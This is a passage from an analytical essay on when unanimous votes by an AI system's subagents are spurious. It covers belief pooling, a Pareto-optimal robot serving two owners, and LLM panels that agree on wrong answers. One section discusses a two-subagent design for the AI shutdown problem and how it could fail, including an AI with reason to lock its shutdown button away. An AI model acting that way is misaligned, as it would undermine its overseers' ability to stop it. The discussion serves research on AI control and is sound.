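A weakness of geometric pooling is that its result depends on how finely the states are divided. Suppose we split state 2 of the facility purchase into 2a and 2b, which have the same payoffs for everyone. A gives the three states probabilities of 0.8, 0.19 and 0.01, and B gives them 0.2, 0.01 and 0.79. They disagree about state 1 as much as before, and linear pooling still gives it a probability of 0.5. But geometric pooling now gives it about 0.75, because A and B disagree so strongly about 2a and 2b that the products of their probabilities for those states are small. An agent with a weight of 0.9 on A needs a probability above 0.625, so it would refuse the facility before the split and buy it afterwards. Someone who wanted the sale could therefore bring it about by adding irrelevant detail to the list of states.

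Dietrich replies that an ideal agent would work with the finest possible states from the start, so nobody could split them further. He concedes that this doesn't help in practice. But he adds that people's own probabilities also shift when someone describes the possibilities in more detail, so linear pooling isn't robust either.

It may be better to choose the rule by asking where the members' numbers came from. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out which rule gives the correct probability in which situation:

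- If one of several alternative models or readings of the situation applies and nobody knows which, the average is correct, with the probability of each alternative as its weight.
- If the members started from the same prior and have independent evidence, the approver should multiply their odds and correct for the prior, as we did when A and B exchanged evidence.
- If the members' reports repeat the same evidence, geometric pooling with equal weights is correct. It is also correct if the members have independent evidence and an even prior, but each reports the square of the odds that its evidence supports.

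For reported probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8, an equal average gives 0.55, geometric pooling gives 0.57 and multiplying the odds gives 0.63. All three are above one half, so the choice of method doesn't matter if the purchase only requires the event to be more likely than not. It matters if the purchase requires, say, a 60 percent chance, because only multiplying the odds gives a figure that high.

Pivato and Tchouante would choose the benchmark's group belief separately from its weights on the members. They regard the first choice as a question about knowledge and the second as a question of ethics, and see no reason why one theorem should answer both. Their unanimity condition applies only to events that members with very different beliefs give almost the same probability. For example, people who disagree about a measurement will still agree that its tenth decimal place is about equally likely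 to be odd or even. Unanimity about gambles on such events is enough to show that the group should use a weighted sum of utilities, but it doesn't restrict the group's belief. An approver can likewise fix the weights with the owner of the units first, then work out the best forecast separately.

A neural network's architecture may already fix the pooling rule. Lee and colleagues note that many networks add scores from their parts and then convert the sums into probabilities, which amounts to geometric pooling of the parts' own distributions. They prove that if each member's welfare is the logarithm of its own probability, and the members' distributions differ, linear pooling can't benefit some members without harming another. Geometric pooling can benefit every member, but only if there are at least three possible outcomes. These results concern how a network might combine its subagents'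 probabilities, not which forecast an approver should trust.

A composite could also let its members talk until they share one belief. *Deliberative Democracy and Utilitarianism* (Billot and Qu, 2022) proposes this for the duel, as an alternative to restricting the Pareto principle. Each person repeatedly replaces his opinion with an average of everyone's opinions, weighted by how much he trusts each of them. In the paper's example, the first person trusts himself and the other equally, and the second gives himself three quarters of the weight. They converge on a belief that gives one third of the weight to the first person's original opinion and two thirds to the second's.

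If A and B did the same, with A in the first role, their probability for state 1 would settle at 0.4 with linear averaging and about 0.39 with geometric averaging. A would then refuse the facility, which would end the spurious agreement. But B has twice as much influence as A only because B gave A's opinion less weight than A gave B's. Neither agent has to offer evidence, so the consensus may be no closer to the truth than the opinions it replaced.

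### A purchase that passes the test and fails the benchmark

The facility purchase fails the shared-belief test, and an agent with equal weights also refuses it. The two methods can come apart, though, even with equal weights. Suppose a seller offers A and B a second purchase. In state 1, A gains 10 units and B loses 4. In state 2, A loses 6 and B gains 3. A gives state 1 a probability of 0.4 and B gives it 0.05, so they expect to gain

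for A, 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 6 = 0.4 units

for B, −0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 3 = 2.65 units

Both agents vote yes. A needs a probability above 0.375 and B needs one below about 0.43, so the purchase passes the shared-belief test. A's own belief of 0.4 meets both conditions, and B would still expect to gain 0.2 units at that probability.

A single agent with equal weights gains 3 in state 1 and loses 1.5 in state 2, so it needs a probability above one third. Linear pooling with equal weights gives 0.225, and geometric pooling gives about 0.16:

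| Probability of state 1 | A's expected gain | B's expected gain | The single agent's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (A's belief) | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| 0.225 (linear pooling) | −2.4 | +1.4 | −0.5 |
| 0.16 (geometric pooling) | −3.5 | +1.9 | −0.8 |
| 0.05 (B's belief) | −5.2 | +2.65 | −1.3 |

The single agent refuses the acquisition under either pooled belief. The vote passed the shared-belief test because there is a belief under which both members would favor the acquisition, but B's actual belief is far from it. B expects to do well mainly because it thinks A is almost certain to lose 6 units.

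Whether to buy therefore depends on how much the approver trusts A's forecast. With linear pooling, the agent buys if A's belief gets more than about 81 percent of the weight, and with geometric pooling if it gets more than about 89 percent. The agent could also buy because it cares less about A. At a probability of 0.225, it would buy if its utility weight on A were below about 0.37, since it would mostly count B's gain. That would be an odd reason for the approver to go ahead if A had voted yes because A expected to gain.

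The second purchase is an example of Raiffa's case, in which every expert on a panel prefers one option but the panel's averages favour the other. Gilboa and colleagues report that Raiffa thought it correct to go by the averages. But his experts were advisers who lost nothing by being overruled, whereas A and B stand to gain or lose from the purchase, so it is less obvious that going by the averages is correct here.

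If every member would gain under every member's belief, the demanding test Gayer and colleagues proposed, then every member also gains under any average of those beliefs, so a single agent with such a belief says yes whatever its weights. Geometric pooling doesn't guarantee this with three or more states, because the pooled belief may not be an average of the members' beliefs. In Dietrich's duel, it gives state 1 a probability of about 0.50 and state 2 about 0.12, whereas any average of the men's beliefs that gives 0.50 to state 1 gives 0.10 to state 2.

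### Should agreement for conflicting reasons count?

So far we have treated a conflict between the vote and the benchmark as a mark against the vote. Mongin defends this with an argument about reasons. An observer who ranks one option above another should have a reason. A preference by itself isn't a reason, since someone can prefer to go on smoking even though stopping would be better for him. An observer who relies only on the members has only their preferences and their reasons for them to go on. If the members' reasons conflict, the observer has no reason to side with the vote unless he brings in a principle for deciding between those reasons.

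Mongin argues that spurious unanimity gives the observer no reason to prefer the unanimous choice or its opposite, so the observer's deliberation has no result. The observer may still decide that the people of L should have their bridge, but must then agree with either the modernisers or the traditionalists about what it will do. The single-agent benchmark supplies the kind of principle that Mongin thinks the bare vote lacks, because the approver chooses the weights and the pooled belief. Anyone who rejects those choices can reasonably reject the verdict too.

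One objection to this is based on consent. If A and B own their units, know the risks and agree to the purchase, stopping them means preventing two competent parties from doing what they both want with their own property. Their reasons don't seem to be anyone else's business. We don't normally require a buyer and a seller of shares to agree about why the trade is a good idea.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because consent can make a decision legitimate without showing that it is a good one. Mongin separates the Pareto principle from what he calls democratic sovereignty, the idea that political decisions are legitimate because they come from the people. A president whom everyone voted for is legitimate even if many voters had tactical reasons. Gilboa and colleagues make a similar distinction about their own example. They don't claim the duel should not take place, only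 that society shouldn't use the men's agreement to justify it. Someone could consistently decline to call the facility a good purchase without forbidding it.

Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, offers a way to tell which consideration matters more. In his example, three judges must decide whether a defendant has to pay damages. The law requires damages only if the defendant had a duty of care, was negligent and caused the harm. Each judge rejects a different one of these points and accepts the other two. All three therefore want to deny damages, but each point has a majority, so a panel that votes point by point will award them.

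Requiring more than two thirds of the votes on each point would solve this case, but Nehring proves that often no such fix exists. If a decision depends on at least five points and no single point can settle it either way, every method of voting point by point will sometimes overrule a unanimous verdict, unless one judge decides everything. The proof covers yes-or-no judgements rather than probabilities, but groups that reason from agreed premises face much the same choice as the single agent.

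Nehring argues that unanimity is compelling when the members share a self-interest in the decision, but weak when they share responsibility for it. His clearest example of shared responsibility is judges, who decide about someone else's money and whose judgement the parties are entitled to see rest on reasons. On this view, Ann and Bill's oil bet concerns only them. If a company has put subagents A and B in charge of 12 of its units, they are in much the same position as the judges. The company wants the units spent well, and two forecasts that can't both be right give it little assurance of that.

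An economist who suspects that beliefs are only a way of describing choices could reject all of this, since, as Duffie objected, choices alone don't separate beliefs from tastes. Dietrich describes two reactions to that problem. Some theorists conclude that an approver should be more cautious about unanimity, because conflicting beliefs may underlie any vote. Others conclude that spurious unanimity has no clear meaning, and go back to respecting every unanimous preference. The second position is more plausible for strangers whose minds we can't inspect than for subagents whose goals a designer wrote down and whose forecasts the approver can ask to see.

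## Check whether the composite's rules let members bet on their disagreement

An approver who can see how a composite works may be able to tell, before any vote, whether it could approve a purchase like the facility. The most important thing to check is whether its members use the same forecasts. In some designs, the members have different goals but use one world model, meaning a single set of forecasts. In others, each member makes its own forecasts, so a unanimous yes can come from forecasts that contradict each other.

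### One world model or several

Suppose A and B vote on the facility but have to use the same forecast. If the forecast gives state 1 a probability of 0.5, each expects 5 units from buying and 6 from keeping, so both vote no. At 0.8, A votes yes, but B expects only 2 units from buying and vetoes it. No forecast can get both to vote yes, because no shared belief supports the purchase. So a composite with one world model and a veto for every member approves only gambles that pass the shared-belief test, provided the members maximise expected utility. Members who instead overweight their best outcome can share a forecast and still both want the facility.

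Changing the decision rule may not help if members keep their separate beliefs. A committee whose members each have a veto still buys the facility, because each member expects 8 units, a gain of 2. *Nash bargaining* also leads to the purchase. It picks the option with the largest product of the members' gains over what they would have without a deal, so buying scores 2 × 2 = 4 and keeping the units scores 0.

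A geometric mean, the square root of the two members' amounts multiplied together, still favors buying. It protects the worst-off member by scoring an option 0 if it leaves anyone with nothing. The facility is certain to leave one member with nothing, but A and B each expect 8 units from it, so when the rule is applied to expected units, buying scores 8 and keeping scores 6. Under a shared belief p, buying would score 10√(p(1 − p)), which is never above 5.

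| How the composite scores an option | Keep | Buy | Buys? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member's expected units, shared belief of 0.5 | 6 and 6 | 5 and 5 | no |
| Each member's expected units, own beliefs | 6 and 6 | 8 and 8 | yes |
| Product of expected gains, own beliefs | 0 | 4 | yes |
| Geometric mean of expected units, own beliefs | 6 | 8 | yes |
| Geometric mean of expected units, shared belief of 0.5 | 6 | 5 | no |
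| Geometric mean of the units in each state, then the average over states | 6 | 0 | no |

The last row shows that the order of the steps matters. If the composite combines the members' results within each state first, buying scores 0 in both states, whatever the members believe.

Members can also change how a committee decides by making contracts with each other. In the pizza example from *Why Not Subagents?*, two vetoes keep John and David on mushroom. The essay proposes that John stop vetoing the switch to anchovy in return for David no longer vetoing the switch from anchovy to pepperoni. If one switch is offered more often than the other, the contract decides at random whether each veto lapses, with the chances set so that the pair end up with anchovy as often as before. The only change is that they sometimes get pepperoni, which both prefer, instead of mushroom. The essay argues that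 members will keep making such contracts until the committee ranks all its options as a single utility maximiser would.

This argument assumes that John and David agree about how often each offer will come up. According to the essay, if they disagree, they may not find chances that suit them both, but they can then bet or buy insurance. So the freedom to make contracts can make a committee with shared beliefs behave more like a single agent, but it also lets a committee with different beliefs gamble.

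### A robot with two owners

A composite can look like one agent from the outside and still settle bets between its members. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a robot, owned by Alice and Bob, that will divide a cake between them. It can give the whole cake to either of them or cut it in half. Each owner values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green.

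If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each owner gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green cake to Bob, each owner expects

0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27

Both owners prefer the second policy, which is a bet on the colour. Their utilities then add up to 30 whatever the colour turns out to be, compared with 40 if the robot had cut the cake in half.

The bet fails the shared-belief test. If p is the probability of a red cake, Alice gains from the bet only if 30p is more than 20, so p must be above two thirds. Bob gains only if p is below one third. At even odds, the most favourable shared belief, each owner expects 15 instead of 20. The cake bet is still less wasteful than the facility purchase, because no cake disappears. The total falls only because a second half of the cake is worth less to the winner than a first half would have been to the loser.

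A robot that maximised a fixed weighted sum of the owners' utilities wouldn't make this bet. If the weight on Alice is r, giving her the whole cake scores 30r, halving it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r). The colour doesn't affect these scores, so the robot halves the cake if r is between one third and two thirds, and otherwise always gives it all to the same owner. Critch and Russell prove that every robot of this kind is worse than the bet for at least one owner, judged by that owner's beliefs.

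Their main theorem describes what the robot must do if its policy is to be *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other policy would raise one owner's expected utility without lowering the other's. There must be starting weights w_A and w_B such that, at each step, the robot takes the action that maximises

w_A × P_A(observations) × E_A[U_A] + w_B × P_B(observations) × E_B[U_B]

P_A(observations) is the probability Alice gave to what the robot has seen so far, given its actions, and E_A[U_A] is the utility she would expect from the action after seeing the same things. The terms for Bob work the same way. So the robot uses each owner's beliefs to judge what is good for that owner, and it gives more weight to the owner whose beliefs better predicted its observations.

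Suppose the starting weights are equal and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Scaled to add up to 1, these are 0.9 and 0.1, so giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27 and halving it scores 20. The robot would carry out both sides of the bet for any starting weight on Alice between 2/11 and 9/11.

The proof first shows that a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the owners' expected utilities, each calculated using that owner's beliefs. An imaginary agent would maximise the same sum if it thought a weighted coin toss had decided whether Alice or Bob was right about both how the world works and which goals to pursue. When this agent sees a red cake, Bayes' rule makes it more confident that Alice is right, and that confidence is the weight it gives her goals. If the owners have the same beliefs, every observation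 is equally likely whichever of them is right, so the weights never change, which gives Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum as a special case.

If A and B own such a robot and its only options are to buy the facility or keep the units, it will buy at any starting weights. Both expect 8 units from buying and 6 from keeping, so keeping the units isn't Pareto-optimal. An approver who only checked whether the robot's choices were consistent would find nothing wrong, since the imaginary agent in the proof is an expected-utility maximiser. But that agent's goals, unlike those of the single-agent benchmark, depend on which world it thinks it is in. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) calls this link between goals and worlds a fiction, and says that people often regard such mixing of "is" and "ought" as a mistake.

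Critch and Russell nevertheless see betting as an advantage. They want countries to share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build their own, and each country will find a shared system more attractive if it expects to win the bets. That is a good reason for a designer to allow bets when the parties could walk away. But it doesn't make the owners' agreement stronger evidence that the policy is good, because Alice and Bob can't both be right about the colour.

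### Before the robot bets, and afterwards

The theorem assumes that the owners' beliefs are common knowledge and that, knowing what the other believes, neither wants to change their own. Critch says this assumption is unrealistic if Alice knows that Bob has seen something she hasn't. She might then offer him more weight in the robot's decisions in return for his information.

He also warns that owners may misreport their beliefs. The cake example shows how. Suppose the starting weights are equal, Bob reports his beliefs honestly, and Alice says that she thinks the two colours equally likely. If the cake is red, the weights are in the ratio 0.5 to 0.1 and she still gets all of it. If it is green, the ratio is 0.5 to 0.9. That puts about 36 percent of the weight on her, just over the third that she needs for the robot to cut the cake in half. By her real beliefs she now expects

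0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29

instead of 27. An approver therefore shouldn't take the beliefs that members report to such a system at face value.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent that follows the theorem. It moves around a grid called FrozenLake, which has two kinds of goal. The first owner wants it to reach goal 1 and believes every move works as intended. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes each move has a 20 percent chance of sliding it onto the wrong square.

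When every move worked, the agent set off towards goal 2, but by the ninth frame, after eight successful moves, it turned towards goal 1. The second owner would have given eight successes a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17. If the weights started equal, that would cut the second owner's share from one half to about 14 percent. In a slippery world, the agent's first move went wrong. The first owner had thought this impossible and so lost all influence at once, and the agent went to goal 2.

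The researchers also estimated how the deal looks to the losing owner, who might be tempted to stop cooperating. At each point on the route, they ran 100 simulations in a world that worked as that owner believed. When every move worked, the second owner lost influence from the first move, but it still expected a good result until about the ninth frame because it thought a slip was likely and would restore its position. Its expected reward then fell sharply. The experiments confirm that the program settles bets as the theorem requires. They had no human owners, so they don't show whether real ones would keep to the agreement after losing.

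The online essay *Complete Class* compares this system with futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal that people should vote on values but bet on beliefs. Under futarchy, someone who loses a bet loses money but keeps their vote. In Critch's system, members bet their voting stake, so a member who predicts badly has less say about goals as well as forecasts. The essay calls this harsh but says rational agents would happily make the trade. If A gives each of two observations a probability of 0.8, B gives each 0.2, and both come true, equal weights become 16 to 1. A composite that began by serving both members could therefore soon serve mostly A.

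### Voting on the rules

Members can also bet when they choose how to make later decisions. In *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, for example, supporters and opponents of an amendment both welcome a two-thirds rule because each camp expects to win under it.

To apply the shared-belief test, suppose there are nine members, so the amendment needs six votes, and the alternative is to toss a coin. Each member values the result it wants at 1 and the other result at 0. If q is the probability that at least six members support the amendment, the rule is worth q to a supporter and 1 − q to an opponent, and the coin is worth one half to both. Supporters prefer the rule only if q is above one half, and opponents only if q is below one half, so no shared belief makes both camps prefer it.

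The rule can also be bad for everyone under a shared belief. Suppose the members know that five of the nine will support the amendment, but think every group of five is equally likely to be the supporters. The amendment then fails, and each member has only a 4/9 chance of getting the result it wants. Under the opposite rule, which passes whatever the two-thirds rule rejects and vice versa, the chance would be 5/9. The paper proves that only weighted majority rules that never produce a tie avoid this problem under every belief.

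If A and B agree that whichever of them forecasts better will control the units, each may be agreeing because it expects to win. An approver should run the shared-belief test when the members adopt such a rule, because the losing member may no longer have a say by the time the rule leads to a purchase.

### Subagents with different beliefs on purpose

Sometimes a designer wants the subagents to disagree. The *shutdown problem* is to build an AI that shuts down when people press a button but doesn't try to influence whether they press it. One proposed design has two subagents, one that wants to do the AI's normal work and one that wants the AI to shut down. Until the button's state is settled, the AI takes an action only if both subagents agree to it, and otherwise it takes a default action.

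Each subagent also assumes that something outside the normal chain of causes will set the button. The working subagent plans as if the button will certainly stay unpressed, and the shutdown subagent as if it will certainly be pressed. Neither thinks its actions can affect the button, so neither sees any point in tampering with it.

The designers expect the two to bet all their influence against each other. The working subagent promises to follow the other's wishes if the button is pressed, and expects to lose nothing because it believes the button won't be. The shutdown subagent promises to follow the working subagent's wishes if the button isn't pressed. The AI then works if nobody presses the button and shuts down if somebody does, as the designers want. If the alternative were for each subagent to have half the influence either way, no shared belief would make both prefer the bet.

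The same beliefs could lead the AI to overpay if someone offered it a facility. Let "unpressed" be state 1 and "pressed" be state 2, and suppose the shutdown subagent also wants units, perhaps to shut down in an orderly way. Each subagent gives up 6 units and is certain that it will get the facility. Both therefore vote for any facility worth more than 6 units to the winner, so they could pay 12 units for one worth 7.

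But the subagents avoid this if they make the influence bet first. The working subagent then expects to control all 12 units if nobody presses the button, and the shutdown subagent expects to control all 12 if somebody does. A facility worth 7 units, or even 10, would leave each of them with less, so both refuse.

The influence bet doesn't protect the AI from wagers that exploit the assumption about the button itself. Suppose an outsider offers to pay the AI 1.5 units if the button's state doesn't match what the person in charge decided, and to take 1 unit if it does. Both subagents think that the button will ignore the person's decision. If they also think that the person is equally likely to decide either way, each expects

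0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 units

and both accept. The button works, so the AI loses 1 unit every time. This wager passes the shared-belief test, because both subagents would gain if people's decisions really had no effect on the button. An approver has to know that this belief is false.

The design's main author has suggested adding a third subagent that has realistic forecasts and cares only about making money from the AI's internal bets. Its bets would pull the probabilities that the AI acts on back towards realistic ones. It isn't clear whether this subagent would also give the AI a reason to influence the button. A separate objection is that the button's state matters a great deal to the AI, but the AI has no reason to let people reach the button, so it might lock the button away.

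Different beliefs can also make subagents refuse good investments. For an AI that runs for many steps, the design has one subagent for each step at which somebody might first press the button. Suppose an investment costs 1 at the first step and brings in 10 at every later step. A subagent that is certain the AI will shut down after the first step expects only the cost, so it may veto the investment.

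### Subagents inside one network

It is harder to say what the members believe when they are parts of one neural network. In a "unanimously compositional" group, as Lee and colleagues define it, every subagent benefits from pooling, which means that

E_own[W] ≤ E_pooled[W]

where W is its welfare, the left side uses its own distribution and the right side uses the pooled one.

The two sides of this inequality can differ even if only the forecast changes. Suppose that A and B already own the facility, and each gives only a 20 percent chance to the state in which the facility is its own. Each expects 2 units. Geometric pooling with equal weights gives each state a probability of one half, so each member now expects 5. Both count as better off, although the facility is the same and one of them will still get nothing. If each had given its own state an 80 percent chance, their expectations would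 have dropped from 8 to 5 and both would count as worse off.

In Lee and colleagues' model, an agent's distribution describes the outcomes it tries to bring about, so replacing that distribution with the pooled one changes what happens, and the comparison makes sense. But an approver deciding whether to buy a facility can't choose the state, and would have to compare buying with not buying under the same distribution.

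When welfare is the logarithm of a subagent's own probability, two subagents can't both benefit from pooling if there are only two outcomes. A subagent that gives the first outcome a probability above one half prefers that outcome, so it benefits only if the pooled probability is higher than its own. The pooled probability lies between the two subagents' probabilities. If both are above one half, the subagent with the higher one loses, and if they are on opposite sides of one half, both subagents lose. When 0.8 and 0.2 are pooled to 0.5, each subagent's expected log probability falls from −0.50 to −0.92.

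With three outcomes, two subagents can both benefit if there is a compromise they both like:

| | Compromise | Plan that suits A | Plan that suits B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's distribution | 70 percent | 29.9 percent | 0.1 percent |
| B's distribution | 70 percent | 0.1 percent | 29.9 percent |
| Geometric pool | 95.3 percent | 2.35 percent | 2.35 percent |

Each subagent almost rules out the plan that suits the other, so the pool gives both plans a low probability. Each subagent's expected log probability rises from −0.62 to −0.53. The linear average would keep the compromise at 70 percent and give each of the other plans 15 percent. Lee and colleagues compare linear pooling to picking one subagent at random and letting it choose, which is bad for any subagent that strongly dislikes another's choices.

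They prove that even under unanimity in this sense, a subagent can benefit from joining a group while one of the smaller subagents that make it up is worse off. So if A is itself a composite, a yes from A doesn't mean that all of A's parts would agree.

An approver can't work out a network's subagents from its outputs. By another of their theorems, any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of different subagents that pool back to it. They add that the subagents in their model need not correspond to identifiable circuits in a trained network. If a network acts on one pooled distribution for the states and gives its goals fixed weights, it is a single agent for our purposes and would turn down the facility if those weights were equal. The risk of spurious agreement arises when parts keep separate forecasts and have to approve a decision jointly.

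### Let the members bet with each other

Members with different beliefs will be tempted by a seller's offer if they have no cheaper way to bet. A and B could agree that A gets all 12 units in state 1 and B gets all 12 in state 2. With beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2, they would compare their options like this:

| | Units for A and B in state 1 | Units for A and B in state 2 | Units each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
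| Keep the units | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 | 6 |
| Buy the facility | 10 and 0 | 0 and 10 | 8 |
| Winner takes 11 | 11 and 1 | 1 and 11 | 9 |
| Winner takes 12 | 12 and 0 | 0 and 12 | 9.6 |

Both prefer either internal bet to the purchase, so the seller has nothing to offer them.

This works for any purchase that leaves the members with fewer units in total in every state. They can write a contract that gives each member what it would have had after the purchase, plus an equal share of the units they save by not buying. The contract uses only units they already have. For the facility, the winner gets 10 + 1 = 11 units and the loser gets 0 + 1 = 1, as in the third row. Each member gets more in both states than the purchase would have given it, so any member that likes having more units prefers the contract, whatever it believes.

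Critch points out more generally that a policy isn't Pareto-optimal if the system could still make a bet that both owners want. A robot that can divide A and B's units between them, as well as buy or refuse, would therefore bet internally and turn the seller down.

The members need a way to learn the state and enforce the contract. If only the buyer of the facility ever finds out which state is true, A and B can't settle their bet without paying to find out. The two economists who had to cut open a pillow to settle their bet had this problem. A and B should also exchange their evidence before they bet, since that might end their disagreement.

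An internal bet can still be a bad idea for whoever owns the units. If the owner only cares about the total, it does no harm, because there are still 12 units in either state. But suppose that each member's project gets less out of each extra unit, with a utility equal to the square root of its units. By its own belief, each member's favourite bet would then give the winner about 11.3 units and the loser about 0.7. An owner who adds up the two utilities gets these totals:

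| | Total utility in either state |
|---|---|
| Keep 6 units each | 4.90 |
| Winner takes 11.3 | 4.20 |
| Winner takes 12 | 3.46 |
| Buy the facility | 3.16 |

The owner would do best to block both the purchase and the bet. If the owner can't or doesn't want to overrule a unanimous vote, allowing the bet is useful because the members will then choose to give up the purchase. But the bet may unbalance the composite, because a member that has lost all its units has little to bargain with next time.

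Internal betting doesn't remove the members' incentive to buy if the purchase raises their total payoff in some state. Suppose again that the facility would be worth 10 units to A in state 1 and 14 to B in state 2. A expects 8 units from buying, and B expects 0.8 × 14 = 11.2. The members have only 12 units to divide without the purchase, so any internal contract that gave A an expected 8 units could give B an expected 10 at most, and both would still vote to buy. This purchase also fails the shared-belief test, so the approver still has to run the test even if the members can bet with each other.

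## Look at the reasons behind agreement in panels of language models

Many composites in use today are panels of language models that vote on an answer, sometimes after discussing it. The members are often copies of one model, so they share most of their beliefs and goals. Their agreement is therefore rarely spurious in the economists' sense, which usually requires both opposed goals and opposed beliefs. But they can still agree for different reasons, and they can all be wrong together.

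Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, studied how far copies of a model think alike. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases, such as whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf. Some answers were probabilities and others were decisions. For the most capable models, a single number per case, which Smolin and Wilder treat as the model's degree of belief, predicted the answers well. They then had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case five separate times, and asked for probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in these probabilities came from which piece of reasoning the model had followed. One copy's answers helped predict another copy's decisions, but usually not as well as the other copy's own answers did.

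So copies start out alike and drift apart as they think, though not necessarily as far as probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, since half of a small variation is still small. Suppose A and B are copies of one model, instructed to serve different projects. If both put the probability of state 1 near one half, both vote against the facility. If they drift to 0.53 and 0.47, they can overpay slightly, as in the rain example.

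Shared mistakes are a more common problem. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of one model each judged a teammate. For Claude models, all three were wrong together between 4.7 and 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Panels of different models also share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent.

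Adding members doesn't fix this. The classical argument for large committees depends on members erring independently, so that their errors cancel out. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that if members tend to err on the same cases, some error remains however large the committee is. Correlated errors can also change how many votes a committee should require to accept something.

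### Unanimous and wrong

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, measured how often this happens with medical questions. Their system samples eight answers to each multiple-choice question from one model, Qwen3-8B, and stops if all eight agree.

| Set of questions | Unanimous at once | Wrong, out of those unanimous answers |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (licensing-exam style) | 59 percent | 13.4 percent (100 of 746) |
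| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59 percent | 17.7 percent |
| MedMCQA | 55 percent | 22.3 percent |
| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 29 percent | 79.0 percent |

On the expert questions, a unanimous answer was far more likely to be wrong than right. Counting votes can't separate the right unanimous answers from the wrong ones, because the count is always eight to zero. The shared-belief test can't separate them either. All eight samples have the same goal and much the same belief, so every one of these votes would pass.

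Wang and colleagues therefore go beyond counting votes in two ways. One is to check whether the rationales support one another. The eight rationales should give the same explanation if the model has learned the answer, but they may each contain a different made-up explanation if it has a misconception. The system takes the concluding claim from each rationale, and a second model estimates whether the claims in each pair imply each other. This helps only a little. Given one right and one wrong unanimous answer chosen at random, the right one has the better-matched rationales about 59 percent of the time on MedQA and 61 percent on MMLU-Pro, compared with 50 percent by chance.

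The other check tests whether the vote survives counter-evidence. The model writes search queries that might turn up evidence against its own answer, the system retrieves documents, and all eight samples answer again with those documents. Across the three easier sets, this overturned 14.0 to 26.5 percent of the wrong majority answers but only 3.3 to 5.5 percent of the right ones. The content of the documents seems to matter. Telling the model to play devil's advocate without any documents overturned none of the 746 MedQA votes, and irrelevant documents overturned 1 percent of the wrong ones.

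A vote that survives counter-evidence is only slightly more trustworthy than before. With neutral instructions, counter-evidence overturned 12.0 percent of the wrong MedQA answers (about 12 of 100) and 3.6 percent of the right ones (about 23 of 646). If an approver threw out every answer that flipped, 88 of the remaining 711 would be wrong, lowering the error rate from 13.4 to 12.4 percent.

The checks work better when they are combined and when the system counts how many of the eight samples kept their answer, instead of looking only at whether the majority did. The system reduced its error rate to 9.0 percent by answering about 55 percent of the unanimous MedQA questions and referring the rest to a doctor. These results come from small models answering multiple-choice questions. Larger models would presumably do better on the same exams, but results on the expert questions suggest that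 the problem returns wherever the questions are hard for the model.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, call this pattern "confabulation consensus". They arrange the members' reasoning as a tree and have a separate model judge the evidence at each point where two lines of reasoning diverge. This raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points over majority voting. On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, the method found the right answer 65 percent of the time. It needs a dissenter, so it is of little use when everyone agrees.

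### Reasons that differ and reasons that conflict

Differing rationales may be a bad sign in medicine, but Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, found something closer to the opposite in moderating online comments. They gave one model five sets of instructions, each telling it to focus on harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each of the five agents decided whether to keep or remove 600 items from a collection of possible hate speech, and explained why. They sorted the items by whether the agents agreed and whether their explanations were similar, then compared how much human annotators had disagreed about the items in each group, on a scale from 0 to 1.

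| Agents' verdicts | Agents' reasons | Items | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | 118 | 0.351 |
| Same | Similar | 24 | 0.638 |
| Different | Different | 382 | 0.751 |
| Different | Similar | 76 | 0.782 |

People disagreed least about the items on which the agents reached the same verdict for different reasons. This is probably because some comments are objectionable from every angle, and others are harmless from every angle, so each agent finds support for the verdict in its own instructions. Wawer and Chudziak suggest accepting such verdicts automatically and keeping all the explanations. The result is preliminary, because only 24 items fell into the group with similar reasons and human agreement doesn't show that a verdict is right.

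Similarity is also too crude a measure for our purpose, because it doesn't separate explanations that contradict each other from those that differ but can both be true. For example, a comment can both threaten someone and break the law. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) describes three agents that all recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat but give incompatible reasons. One says that the drug stimulates a receptor that speeds up the heart, another that it blocks a receptor that slows the heart down, and the third that it inhibits an enzyme. The recommendation is correct, but at least two of the explanations must be wrong.

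An agreement is spurious when any member would no longer vote yes if another member's reason turned out to be the true one. Contradictory reasons alone don't make it spurious.

| Agreement | Can all the reasons be true? | Would each member still vote yes if another's reason were the true one? | Shared-belief test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators remove a threatening comment as harmful and as illegal | yes | yes | pass |
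| Three agents recommend atropine | no | yes, if the drug works anyway | pass |
| A and B buy the facility | no | no | fail |

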